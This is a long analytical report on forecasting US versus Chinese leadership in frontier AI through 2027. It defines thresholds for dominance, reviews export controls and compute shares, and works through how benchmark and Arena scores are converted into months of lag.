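# Forecasting US and Chinese leadership in frontier AI through 2027: what would count as dominance and how likely it is

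## The two contenders and what a forecaster has to predict

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability that any developer has reached at a given time. Today's frontier models write software, work through research problems and carry out long computer tasks with little supervision. Almost all of them come from companies in the United States or China. According to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025), policymakers in both countries regard AI and the chips it depends on as critical to national security and global leadership. This is why there is interest in whether either country will dominate the field. A forecast through 31 December 2027, about thirteen months away, has three possible outcomes: the United States dominates, China dominates, or neither does.

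### The developers

Three American companies lead. Anthropic makes the Claude models, OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models it runs on, and Google makes Gemini. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) describes the frontier as largely a contest among these three. Meta, which owns Facebook, and SpaceX's AI division (formerly xAI) also train large models. In September 2026 both had models that ranked above Kimi K3, the Chinese model that surprised Silicon Valley that summer, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026).

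Kimi comes from Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up. DeepSeek, the Chinese developer best known abroad, began as a side project at a quantitative hedge fund. Its R1 model, released in January 2025, cost less than similar American systems and shook stock markets around the world. Z.ai, also known as Zhipu, came out of Tsinghua University and makes the GLM models. Alibaba, the e-commerce company, makes Qwen. Gul counts dozens of Chinese companies with competitive models, including ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu and the food delivery company Meituan.

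Gul thinks this dispersion is a strength, because China would stay at the frontier even if one or two firms failed, and because outsiders cannot easily guess where the next strong model will come from. The argument has some merit, since a country's position depends on its single best model, whoever built it, and more firms mean more chances of building a strong one. But much of Gul's evidence concerns things other than frontier capability, such as a video generator from ByteDance and the traffic that models from Xiaomi and Meituan won on OpenRouter, a marketplace where price also affects which models people choose. Dozens of firms must also share a limited supply of chips, which may leave none of them with enough for the largest training runs.

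The two sides also distribute their models differently. Most leading Chinese models are open-weight, meaning their developers publish the parameters (the numbers set during training) and anyone with the hardware can download and run the models. The leading American models are closed, so customers can use them only through a company's service. Until R1 appeared, however, the most prominent open-weight models were Meta's Llama series, according to Understanding AI's *The best Chinese open-weight models* (2025).

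There are exceptions in both countries. Alibaba has kept its larger Qwen 4 model closed, as Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reports, and Amazon published the weights of a model named Ergo on 1 December 2026. These exceptions matter to a forecaster because many published comparisons are between open and closed models, and readers treat them as comparisons between China and the United States. That reading is mostly right. In the 3 December ranking in Raschka's (2026) *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the best open-weight model was Chinese and Ergo was well behind it. But a strong American open-weight release would narrow the gap between open and closed models without bringing China any closer to the United States.

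### What a frontier model takes

A frontier model begins as a network of billions or trillions of parameters with arbitrary values. In pre-training, the developer feeds it text, compares its prediction of each next word with the actual word, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this across trillions of words. In post-training, the developer gives the model tasks, such as repairing a program, and adjusts the parameters towards whatever scores well. Running the finished model also takes computation, because each word of an answer requires another pass through the network. The computing power used for all this is usually called compute, and it comes from specialised chips.

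A developer also needs data, researchers and electricity. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, compares the two countries on these inputs and concludes that the shortage of advanced chips and memory is what holds China back:

- **Electricity:** China generates about twice as much as the United States, but industry uses almost two-thirds of it, and power is of little help without chips to run on it.
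- **Data:** Laboratories in both countries pre-train on largely the same, mostly Western, internet.
- **Researchers:** Of 100 Chinese-origin AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025. Chinese laboratories pay roughly an eighth of what American ones do.

Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, is arguing against American alarm about China. A writer with the opposite aim would emphasize the researchers who returned to China, such as Moonshot's chief executive, Yang Zhilin. Still, it is hard to see how a surplus of electricity or talent could make up for a shortage of chips within thirteen months.

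Those chips depend on a few companies. Nvidia, an American company, designs most of them but doesn't manufacture them. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *2026 AI Index Report*. TSMC in turn relies on extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which imprint circuit patterns onto silicon wafers. Gizmodo reports that ASML, a Dutch company, is still the only one able to build these machines. China does have chips of its own. Huawei supplies a small but growing part of the world's AI computing power, by Stanford HAI's count, and Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model without Nvidia hardware.

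Because the supply chain is so narrow, the US government could restrict China's access to it. From 2018 it restricted sales to particular Chinese firms, above all Huawei. On 7 October 2022 it introduced controls on China as a whole, which the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022) describes. Exporters now needed a licence to send China certain advanced chips, parts for supercomputers, or equipment for factories that make logic chips at 16 or 14 nanometres or below. If the factory was Chinese-owned, the bureau would refuse the licence by default. The rules also covered some chips made in foreign factories that use American technology, so they could bind a manufacturer in Taiwan. The bureau's stated reasons were China's use of such chips in advanced weapons, military planning and human rights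 abuses.

Nvidia responded by making weaker chips for the Chinese market. Its H800 exchanged data with neighbouring chips at 400 gigabytes a second instead of 600, which put it under the threshold. DeepSeek used the H800 for its models. China's government had been trying to build a world-leading chip industry since 2014. According to *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, the controls clearly accelerated that drive but made limited progress on their own goals. The US government has since both tightened and loosened the rules. In December 2025, President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China its second-best chip, the H200. The Congressional Research Service's *Legal Authority for Export Controls and Tariffs on Semiconductor Chips* (2026) examines that decision.

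The controls may also help explain why so many Chinese models are open. Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues (2026), in *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem*, counted how often developers copied public code repositories for language models around major American policy events. Weekly copies rose by 0.143 per repository for China-associated projects and by 0.012 for American ones. Their explanation is that models anyone can run and adapt locally are more valuable to people who cannot rely on foreign chips or services. The timing fits this explanation but does not rule out others. For example, the success of R1 might have drawn Chinese developers to open models anyway.

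### From "who is winning?" to a question with an answer

As of early December 2026, American models lead the public rankings. The testing company Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into one score, the Intelligence Index. *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) ranked Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second as of mid-November, with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon next. Tom's Hardware reported that late that month Fable 5.2 scored 65 and the leading Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. Raschka puts the best Chinese models about three months behind, and others put them further behind. These comparisons cover only publicly released models, and laboratories may have stronger ones in private.

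That describes the present. A probability forecast assigns a stated future event a number between 0 and 1, such as 0.7, or 70%. Events with a 70% probability fail to happen three times in ten, so it takes a long record of forecasts, not a single outcome, to show that the numbers are wrong. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about seven in ten of the events they rate at 70% happen.

A common way to grade forecasts is the Brier score, (p − o)², where p is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecast of 0.8 scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it does not, while a forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 either way. A forecaster who believes the true chance is q expects a score of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p². This is smallest when p equals q, so forecasters get their best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. The score only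 works if o is clearly 1 or 0, so the event needs a date and a rule for deciding whether it happened.

The claim that China will catch up can't be proven wrong unless it includes a date, and its probability depends on the time allowed. Dborin (2026) gave an unusually exact date in *Prediction*, running a straight line in June 2026 through the shrinking gap between open-weight and closed models on the Intelligence Index and finding that it would reach zero around 3 December 2026. The forecast was half a joke, and Dborin's own check across 18 separate measures found instead that the gap had stayed at just under five months on average throughout. When the day came, Raschka found Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind on a different index from the company that produces the Intelligence Index. The gap had not closed on the Intelligence Index either.

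The change of index didn't matter there because the miss was wide, but it would decide the result in a closer case. When Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index with version 5 in October, the gap between the best open-weight model and the leader went from 3 points to 12. A forecast that the gap would be under five points at the end of October would have been right on the old version and wrong on the new one. Forecasters therefore write resolution criteria, the rules for settling a question, before they give any numbers. The criteria have to specify the measure, its version, and what happens if the publisher changes or drops it.

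"Who is winning?" has no date and no rule for settling the answer, and people looking at much the same facts give opposite answers. In spring 2026 Stanford HAI said that the performance gap between the two countries had "effectively closed", with the top American model ahead by 2.7%. Within weeks CAISI, a US government testing centre, put DeepSeek's new V4 Pro about eight months behind and said that the gap was widening. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggested that CAISI had a political agenda and pointed out that the Intelligence Index showed a fairly steady gap. By July the American lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks, according to *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026). Two months later Kimi K3, one of the models that had prompted that assessment, had fallen from third in the world to ninth.

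Some of the disagreement is about what counts as winning. China leads in AI publications, patent output and industrial robots, while the United States leads in top models and data centres, so people can call either country the winner depending on the measure they choose. Even people who care only about the models seldom say how large a lead a country would need. Qian asked several people in Washington how far ahead would be far enough, and none seemed to have a clear answer.

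The forecast period ends on 31 December 2027, which is 390 days after 6 December 2026. However, "by the end of 2027" can mean on the last day or at any time before it. According to Stanford HAI, DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the top American model in February 2025. That would have been enough to resolve a question about Chinese parity by the end of 2025 in China's favour under an any-time rule, but it would not have counted under a last-day rule. Dominance should last longer than a few weeks, so the position on the final day should count for more than a brief earlier peak.

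## Four meanings of dominance

In January 2025, President Trump's Executive Order 14179 made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (Federal Register, 2025). The order does not define "dominance"; its definitions section covers only "artificial intelligence". "Sustain" implies that the United States was already dominant, but six months later the administration's *AI Action Plan* described a race "to achieve global dominance", which implies that it was not.

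American officials have also used the language of winning to mean different things. In August 2026 Trump claimed a lead, saying the United States was "way ahead of number two", meaning China, according to Gulf News' *'Digital oil': US 'way ahead' of China in AI, Trump claims*. Michael Selig, who chairs the US commodities regulator, was talking about a resource when he said that America needed to dominate the markets for computing capacity. Trump's preamble to the action plan had gone further than either, calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance", as Computer Weekly reported. A lead of a few months might justify Trump's August remark, but it would fall far short of unchallenged dominance.

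China's published aims are more specific about dates. According to JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026), the government's 2017 AI plan called for China to catch up with the leading nations by 2020, make major breakthroughs by 2025 and become the world's primary AI innovation centre by 2030. The latest Five-Year Plan adds the goal of self-reliance in chips and computing power. A 2025 policy called "AI+" aims for AI devices, agents and applications to reach 70% penetration across China's economy by 2027, a target that Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes as vague and difficult to quantify. China could be on schedule for its 2030 goal in December 2027, when the forecast period ends, and still be behind the US.

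### Four claims and their thresholds

People who talk about dominance are usually making one of four claims. This section lists them from weakest to strongest, each with a threshold that would settle it on 31 December 2027.

| Claim | Definition | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier lead | One country's best model is far ahead of the other's | A lag of at least 12 months on two independent capability indices |
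| Dominant compute share | One country has most of the world's AI computing power | At least 70% of the world total |
| Strategic irrelevance of all others | No other country's AI efforts affect what the leader can do or what others must reckon with | For six months, no rival has been able to build, obtain or counter the leader's key capabilities |
| Decisive strategic advantage | The leader can impose its will on all rivals | No nuclear-armed rival can credibly threaten retaliation, and the leader can keep it that way |

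These thresholds are conventions, and others are defensible. The lag is the number of months since the leading country first had a model as capable as the follower's current best. The next section explains how to compute it from test scores. Rhodium Group reports that Chinese models have trailed American ones by three to fourteen months since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines more than 50 tests. A lag of twelve months is near the top of that range. Using two indices from different publishers guards against revisions like the one to the Intelligence Index in October.

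A country with 70% of the world's compute has more than twice as much as the rest of the world. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, which expresses different AI chips as the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing performance. The question also has to define which machines count as AI compute and whether a country's share is the compute it hosts, owns or can use. The research institute Epoch AI estimated that the United States had 75% and China 15% as of April 2025. *Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) cites a white paper from a Chinese government institute that gives China 39% of "intelligent computing capacity" and the United States 31%. The United States passes the 70% threshold by Epoch AI's estimate, but neither country comes close by the white paper's figures.

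These thresholds are so high that "neither dominates" can be the right answer even when one country is clearly ahead. For example, if the best Chinese model is eight months behind the best US model at the end of 2027, the answer to the question about a frontier lead is still "neither".

### Models and compute can point to different winners

A country can have a dominant compute share without a frontier lead. The United States was in roughly that position in early 2025, when it had about three-quarters of the world's AI compute and DeepSeek's R1 briefly matched the best American model.

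The reverse has no such clear example, but arithmetic shows that it is possible. Suppose country A has 40% of the world's compute and puts half of it into one project, while country B has 50% and divides it equally among five companies. A's project has 20% of the world's compute and each of B's companies has 10%. A can train the larger model and could end up well ahead, even though its share is below the threshold. A country's share could also fall for reasons that have little to do with its models. If American companies built most of their new data centres in India or the Gulf, the share of the world's compute hosted in the United States would fall, even if American developers trained on as many chips as before.

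So the two claims are logically independent, but they will tend to come true together because compute is a cause of capability. A forecaster who gives each a 50% chance can't multiply them and report a 25% chance of both. The chance of both could be anything from 0% to 50%, depending on how the claims are correlated.

Neither claim implies that other countries are irrelevant. China had 15% of world compute in early 2025, which was enough to produce R1. A country 12 months behind will have today's best capabilities in a year if it keeps its pace. Shimabukuro, writing with the AI assistant Copilot in the ETC Journal in February 2026, also considered continued American primacy very likely and the strategic irrelevance of other major powers improbable.

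### What irrelevance would require

A rival becomes irrelevant only if it can't build, obtain, or counter a capability. A rival can build one by training its own model. It can obtain one by downloading open weights, renting access, stealing a model, or distilling one, which means training its own model on another model's outputs. It can counter one by, for instance, repairing the software flaws that an AI hacker would exploit.

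This happened on a small scale in April 2026, when Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find software vulnerabilities and chain them together on its own. Chinese organisations had nothing comparable. Zhou Hongyi, who runs the Chinese cybersecurity firm 360, called this "one-way transparency", meaning that the United States could see China's weaknesses but not the reverse. But this was only one field, and Rhodium Group expected China to have a similar model within months, so the threshold in the table refers to capabilities in the plural and sets a minimum duration. The question would have to list those capabilities in advance, or forecasters will argue afterwards about which ones were key.

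A country should not count as having obtained a capability if the leader can withdraw its access. Clancy and Naugle (2026), in *AI Sovereignty*, compare AI with air power, where a country that buys fighter jets it cannot build always depends on the seller. They add that a small fleet of fifth-generation jets would do well against a larger fleet of second-generation jets. If AI works the same way, a country could have many models and plenty of chips and still be outclassed. The analogy is hard to apply because nobody knows how many months of AI progress make up a generation. A 12-month lag would be crushing if a generation lasts three months, but only a minor disadvantage if it lasts three years.

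Most countries have no frontier models, but that alone does not make them irrelevant. In *The Great AI Game*, Späth (2026) argues that there are two contests. The United States and China compete for the frontier, while other states can get "strategically sufficient" AI without building frontier models themselves, because open models have repeatedly caught up with the frontier within months. Späth adds that this depends on whether the leading companies can stop others from replicating their models. A later section considers whether a lead could make other countries irrelevant in practice.

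The United States could make Chinese AI irrelevant and still lack a decisive strategic advantage, because China could resist by other means. China would still have nuclear weapons. It is also the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical strategic materials, by Rhodium Group's count, and the chip and electronics industries depend on such materials.

### Decisive strategic advantage

This term comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines it as a level of technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. Bostrom was asking whether a single AI project could get that far ahead of the rest. In the book, "superintelligence" means an intellect far beyond the human level. The US government uses "Super Intelligence" more broadly, as the official name for all AI, under a September 2026 order reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues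 order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*.

Later writers have applied Bostrom's idea to states. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) defines the advantage as the ability to secure one's preferred outcomes "across all levers of power" and to keep that position indefinitely. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* notes that domination may require much more than the ability to threaten destruction. Nuclear powers, for example, can already destroy one another's cities, but none of them rules the world.

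According to *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), believers in such an advantage expect a lead in AI to produce leads in other fields, including military technology. They think that beyond some point the leader can maintain or widen those leads indefinitely, and eventually disarm a rival without taking serious losses. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, thinks a lead of "mere months" could be enough if AI progress speeds up sharply, since those months might separate roughly human-level systems from far more capable ones.

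*Against racing to AGI* (2025) objects that AI advanced enough to be decisive against a country with today's AI may not be decisive against one whose AI is only slightly less advanced, which is the kind of rival a leader is likely to face. Military strength may also depend mostly on having large numbers of weapons such as drones, which take time to manufacture whoever designs them. The disagreement is about how much capability a month of lead provides, so no fixed number of months can serve as the threshold.

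*The Manhattan Trap* (2025) suggests a better test, in which an AI system gives its developer a decisive military advantage only if it undermines a nuclear power's ability to credibly threaten retaliation. Outsiders would struggle to confirm this, since a government with such a system might keep it secret. It is easier to tell that a leader lacks this advantage, such as when a rival refuses a demand the leader badly wants met and the leader backs down for fear of retaliation.

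A monopoly on a key capability is not enough for dominance if its holder cannot or will not turn it into control, as the American monopoly on atomic bombs from 1945 to 1949 shows. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014) opened Bostrom's chapter to discussion in an online reading group, where one participant argued that the United States could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another replied that the Soviet Union had already survived the loss of much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. Neither could prove their case, but the United States did not get its way in eastern Europe even while it alone had the bomb.

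A country with a decisive advantage could override its rivals' AI efforts along with everything else, so it is a mistake to assign a higher probability to a decisive advantage than to all other countries being irrelevant.

### Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) gives an unusually concrete description of what an American lead might look like. In its first scenario, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. All the leading laboratories are in the United States. They make a major advance in 2028, and China achieves something similar only in 2029 or 2030. Chinese AI companies find few customers outside a small group of autocracies. In the scenario, these outcomes follow from tighter chip controls, action against distillation and faster adoption of AI in democracies. Anthropic would benefit from the policies it recommends, as the section on other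 people's forecasts discusses.

In the second scenario, those measures are not taken. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China adopts them faster across its economy and armed forces. Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries, running cheaper models that are good enough for most customers.

The first scenario meets the threshold for a frontier lead. It does not make China irrelevant, because China obtains each capability a year or two later and Washington still has to bargain with it over AI governance and trade. A lag of even one year would also be difficult to reach by the end of 2027. A lag can grow by at most one month per month, and only if the follower's best model does not improve. Raschka measured a lag of three months in December, so for it to reach a year, China would have to cover no more than about four months' worth of past American progress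 in the next thirteen months.

The second scenario looks a lot like the present and counts as "neither dominates" on the frontier, but Anthropic says it shifts the balance of power in China's favour. Its introduction also mentions China overtaking America, yet neither scenario describes a Chinese lead or a lag of, say, eight months. The scenarios illustrate what different policies might achieve and do not cover every possibility, so a forecaster should not divide 100% probability between them.

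Anthropic warns that the word "race" wrongly suggests a finish line. It expects an ongoing contest on four fronts: the intelligence of the models, adoption at home, distribution abroad, and political stability during the economic transition. It ranks intelligence first, but accepts that China could make up for weaker models by using them better. The action plan's introduction, which CNAS's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) reproduces, instead compares the contest to the space race, which did have a finish line.

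### Leadership as adoption, industry and standards

Some analysts give that last possibility much more weight. JPMorganChase describes the United States as betting that the best models will lead to an unassailable strategic advantage, while China bets that more will depend on widespread use, low prices, AI in physical machines and the influence over standards that comes from supplying other countries' infrastructure. The bank thinks the United States is ahead overall, but by a narrower and more fragile margin than most people believe.

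Rhodium Group makes a similar case with a longer list of industries. China makes much of the world's electronics and telecoms equipment and has used its protected home market to build up suppliers that then sell abroad. Brazil, India and several EU countries signalled in 2025 that they would follow China's choice of frequencies for part of the mobile spectrum. If AI moves into robots, vehicles and factories, these strengths could matter more than a few months' lead in models.

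That may be right about the 2030s, and Rhodium Group's scenarios are for 2035. It is less helpful for a forecast that ends in 2027, and current measures of adoption conflict. Models from Chinese developers accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face, a large site for sharing models, in 2025, against 31% for American ones. Chinese open-weight models accounted for about 66% of activity on OpenRouter in July 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). But among the world's top 20 AI apps in June, American products had slightly more monthly users than Chinese ones, and among the top 20 AI websites they had far more visits.

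Counting models is also an unreliable way to measure dominance. *Artificial Intelligence* counts 79 Chinese frontier models released in 2025 and 68 American ones, while Rhodium Group counts 45 notable American models and 31 Chinese ones for the same year. A country can also raise its total by releasing many models without bringing its best one any closer to the frontier.

### Why a composite ranking cannot settle the question

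National AI rankings are meant to avoid these disagreements by combining many measures into one score. Examples include Stanford's Global AI Vibrancy Tool and the index in *Quantifying the AI Gap* (2025), which gives the United States 68.1 points and China 59.4 across seven dimensions, with China ahead in one. But someone has to decide how much each dimension counts, and unless one country leads in all of them, some choice of weights will put the other first.

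Rhodium Group, for example, compares China with the "G7+" (the G7 countries plus partners such as South Korea and Taiwan) in eight layers of the technology industry. A ranking based on its verdicts could award two points for dominance of a layer, one for a smaller lead and none for parity.

| Layer | Verdict | Equal weights | Materials, energy and devices count double |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critical raw materials | China dominant | China 2 | China 4 |
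| Energy | China leads | China 1 | China 2 |
| Semiconductors | G7+ dominant | G7+ 2 | G7+ 2 |
| Cloud infrastructure | G7+ dominant | G7+ 2 | G7+ 2 |
| AI models | Parity | 0 | 0 |
| Connectivity | G7+ slight edge | G7+ 1 | G7+ 1 |
| Connected devices | China dominant | China 2 | China 4 |
| Applications and services | G7+ dominant | G7+ 2 | G7+ 2 |
| **Total** | | **G7+ 7, China 5** | **China 10, G7+ 7** |

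With equal weights, the G7+ wins by two points. China wins if materials, energy and devices each get a weight above 1.4, and it wins by three points if they count double. Someone who thinks AI's future is in robots could easily defend weighting those layers that heavily, while someone who thinks it is in data centres could defend giving them less weight.

The AI models layer adds nothing to either total. Yet Rhodium Group also reports that, by the Epoch index, every model to advance the frontier since 2023 was American. A ranking that does not reflect this is a poor way to settle a question about frontier AI, even if it is a good guide to industrial strength.

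## How test scores are turned into a lead in months

Tests of AI models produce percentages. To turn these into a lag in months, an analyst first combines each model's results on many tests into one capability score, then converts the difference between models' scores into time. Both steps involve choices, and in spring 2026 estimates for the same Chinese model ranged from two to eight months behind, depending on those choices.

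### CAISI's method

The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) uses item response theory, a method from school examinations. It estimates how able each student is and how hard each question is, using only a record of who answered what correctly. CAISI treats AI models as the students and test tasks as the questions. CAISI (2026) describes its version in an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro published on 1 May.

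Each model has a capability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The probability that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

where σ is an S-shaped curve called the logistic function. When capability equals difficulty, the model has a 50% chance. One unit more capability raises that to 73%, and two units raise it to 88%. The odds of success, p / (1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ), so a given advantage in capability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task, easy or hard.

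CAISI can't observe θ or δ directly, so it estimates them by finding the values that best fit a table of which models solved which tasks. Tasks that only strong models solve get a high δ, and models that solve such tasks get a high θ. Adding 5 to every θ and every δ would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so the zero point is arbitrary and only differences between scores are meaningful.

The tasks come in benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks on one subject. CAISI sorts its benchmarks into five domains: cyber security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Each domain has equal weight in the fit, and so does each benchmark within a domain. Otherwise, a benchmark with thousands of questions would outweigh one with a few dozen.

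CAISI then converts θ to a scale like the Elo ratings of chess players. On this scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, according to a joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026). A 200-point increase therefore multiplies the odds by about 3.2, which CAISI rounds to three.

CAISI converts a lead in points to a lead in months by plotting the scores of each country's frontier models against their release dates and fitting a straight line to each country's scores. The vertical distance between the lines is the lead in points. The horizontal distance is the lag, which is how long ago the leader's line was at the follower's latest score. If the leader gains r points a month and the gap is G points, the lag is G / r months.

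This lag measures how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. When the trend lines are not parallel, that differs from the time the follower will need to reach the leader's present level. Suppose the leader gains 57 points a month, the follower gains 40, and the gap is 460 points. The leader was at the follower's level about eight months ago, but the follower will need eleven and a half months to reach the leader's. Brand and Lambert (2026), in *Latest open artifacts (#21)*, read CAISI's chart as showing a gap that grows over time. If they are right, a lag of eight months understates how long China would need to catch up with today's American models.

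### DeepSeek V4 Pro, worked through

V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1260, each with a 95% margin of error of 28 points. A gap of 460 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by 10^(460/400), or about 14. With CAISI's rounded figure, a tripling of the odds for every 200 points, the factor is about 12.5. If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, its odds are 1 to 1, so GPT-5.5's are between 12 and 14 to 1, a success rate of about 93%. On a task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 60% of the time.

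V4's score was close to GPT-5's, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier. The American frontier had therefore risen by about 460 points in that time, or 57 points a month. At that pace, the 28-point margin of error on V4's score equals only two weeks either way. But the margin covers statistical noise and not the choice of tests, which had a much larger effect.

The table below applies CAISI's equal weights to the scores it published for V4 and GPT-5.5. A weighted average is not the same as the fitted capability, but it is a fair guide to where the gap comes from, because in this simple form of item response theory (the Rasch model), the total score contains all the information about capability when every AI model takes the same test. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models* covers this property.

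| Benchmark | Weight | GPT-5.5 | V4 Pro | Contribution to the gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (cyber security) | 20% | 71% | 32% | 7.8 |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (abstract reasoning) | 20% | 79% | 46% | 6.6 |
| PortBench (software) | 10% | 78% | 44% | 3.4 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software) | 10% | 81% | 74% | 0.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 10% | 96% | 90% | 0.6 |
| FrontierScience (science) | 10% | 79% | 74% | 0.5 |
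| Three mathematics competitions | 20% | 98% | 96% | 0.4 |
| **Weighted average** | | **83%** | **63%** | **20.0** |

Three benchmarks that together carry half the weight account for almost nine-tenths of the gap. On the others, V4 was within seven percentage points of GPT-5.5, and it tied on one of the mathematics competitions. The cyber security score, which matters most, is also the least reliable, because CAISI tested V4 on only some of those tasks and estimated the rest with the statistical model.

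### The dispute over the eight months

DeepSeek's technical report omits the three benchmarks on which V4 did worst. CAISI also compared the models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, and V4 looked about as capable there as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

DeepSeek's own estimate was more modest. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reported that V4 beat GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.0 Pro on standard reasoning tests but fell slightly short of GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which suggested a lag of "approximately 3 to 6 months". That estimate covers only reasoning, and V4 got its scores by writing out much more reasoning before it answered. In DeepSeek's internal tests of agent work, where a model carries out a long task using software tools, V4 scored close to Claude Opus 4.5, which was then about five months old.

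Outside readers mostly leaned towards the longer end. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* calls DeepSeek's estimate broadly consistent with an American lead of about seven months. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* says the gap feels larger than three to six months.

The main objection to CAISI's figure is that outsiders cannot inspect some of the tests behind it. One of these is PortBench, a private CAISI test in which a model rewrites command-line programs in another programming language. Keeping it private prevents developers from training on it, but also prevents outsiders from checking whether its tasks are fair or running it again. CAISI is also not a neutral party. It belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that "American AI dominates" when CAISI evaluated earlier DeepSeek models in September 2025 (NIST, *CAISI Evaluation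 of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*).

CAISI says that it committed to its benchmarks before seeing V4's results. If so, it did not drop tests because V4 did well on them. It could still have favoured the kinds of test on which earlier Chinese models had been weak, and outsiders have only its word for the commitment.

Some details support CAISI's evaluation. It reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, which makes a faulty set-up less likely. It also reported that V4 cost less than the most comparable American model on five of seven benchmarks, a result that an agency trying to make V4 look bad might have left out. CAISI did not inflate the American models' scores on ARC-AGI-2 either. Its scores for Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 were about six percentage points below the official ones, according to a reader's comment on *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis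 on the forum LessWrong.

The analysis itself provides better support. It found that on private benchmarks the best open-weight models performed like the best closed models of eight to ten months earlier, and that public benchmarks understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Its data have faults, including "private" tests that were not fully private, and it compares open models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones. Even so, a second set of tests showed the same pattern, with models further behind on tests they could not have been trained on. This favours CAISI's estimate of eight months over the two months implied by DeepSeek's choice of tests, but CAISI's estimate could be off by months, rather than the two weeks its error bars suggest.

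### Why 2.7% is not a small gap

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* gives the United States a 2.7% lead and treats this as a sign that the gap has nearly closed. The figure comes from Arena, a website where people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, was rated 1503, and the top Chinese model, Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, was rated 1464.

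Arena ratings work like Elo ratings. If two models are d points apart, the expected share of votes for the higher-rated one is 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)). With the 39-point gap between these models, voters should prefer the American model in about 56% of comparisons. In February 2025, when DeepSeek's R1 was 5 points behind, the expected figure was just under 51%.

Stanford's 2.7% comes from dividing 39 by 1464, but this percentage is meaningless because the zero of an Elo scale is arbitrary. If Arena added 1000 points to every rating, the ratings would predict the same votes, but the gap would shrink to 1.6%. If it subtracted 1000, the gap would be 8.4%. The zero of CAISI's scale is also arbitrary, so the 58% lead that the same division gives GPT-5.5 over V4 is equally meaningless.

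Stanford's figures allow a rough estimate in months. The top American rating rose from 1405 in February 2025 to 1503 in March 2026, or about 7.5 points a month. At that pace, a 39-point lead equals about five months. This is weak evidence because it assumes a steady pace based on only two ratings, but the result is closer to DeepSeek's own estimate for V4 than to no lead at all.

The leading American model beats the leading Chinese one 56% of the time on Arena, while on CAISI's figures the leading American model solves 93% of the tasks that a strong Chinese model solves half the time. The models and dates differ slightly, but the results differ mainly because Arena measures which answer people prefer. If both models answer a question well, the vote depends on style or chance, even if one model would do much better on a harder question. Stanford HAI also warns that ratings may partly reflect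 adaptation to Arena. Developers can test several versions of a model on the site before releasing one publicly, and training on Arena votes improves results there.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

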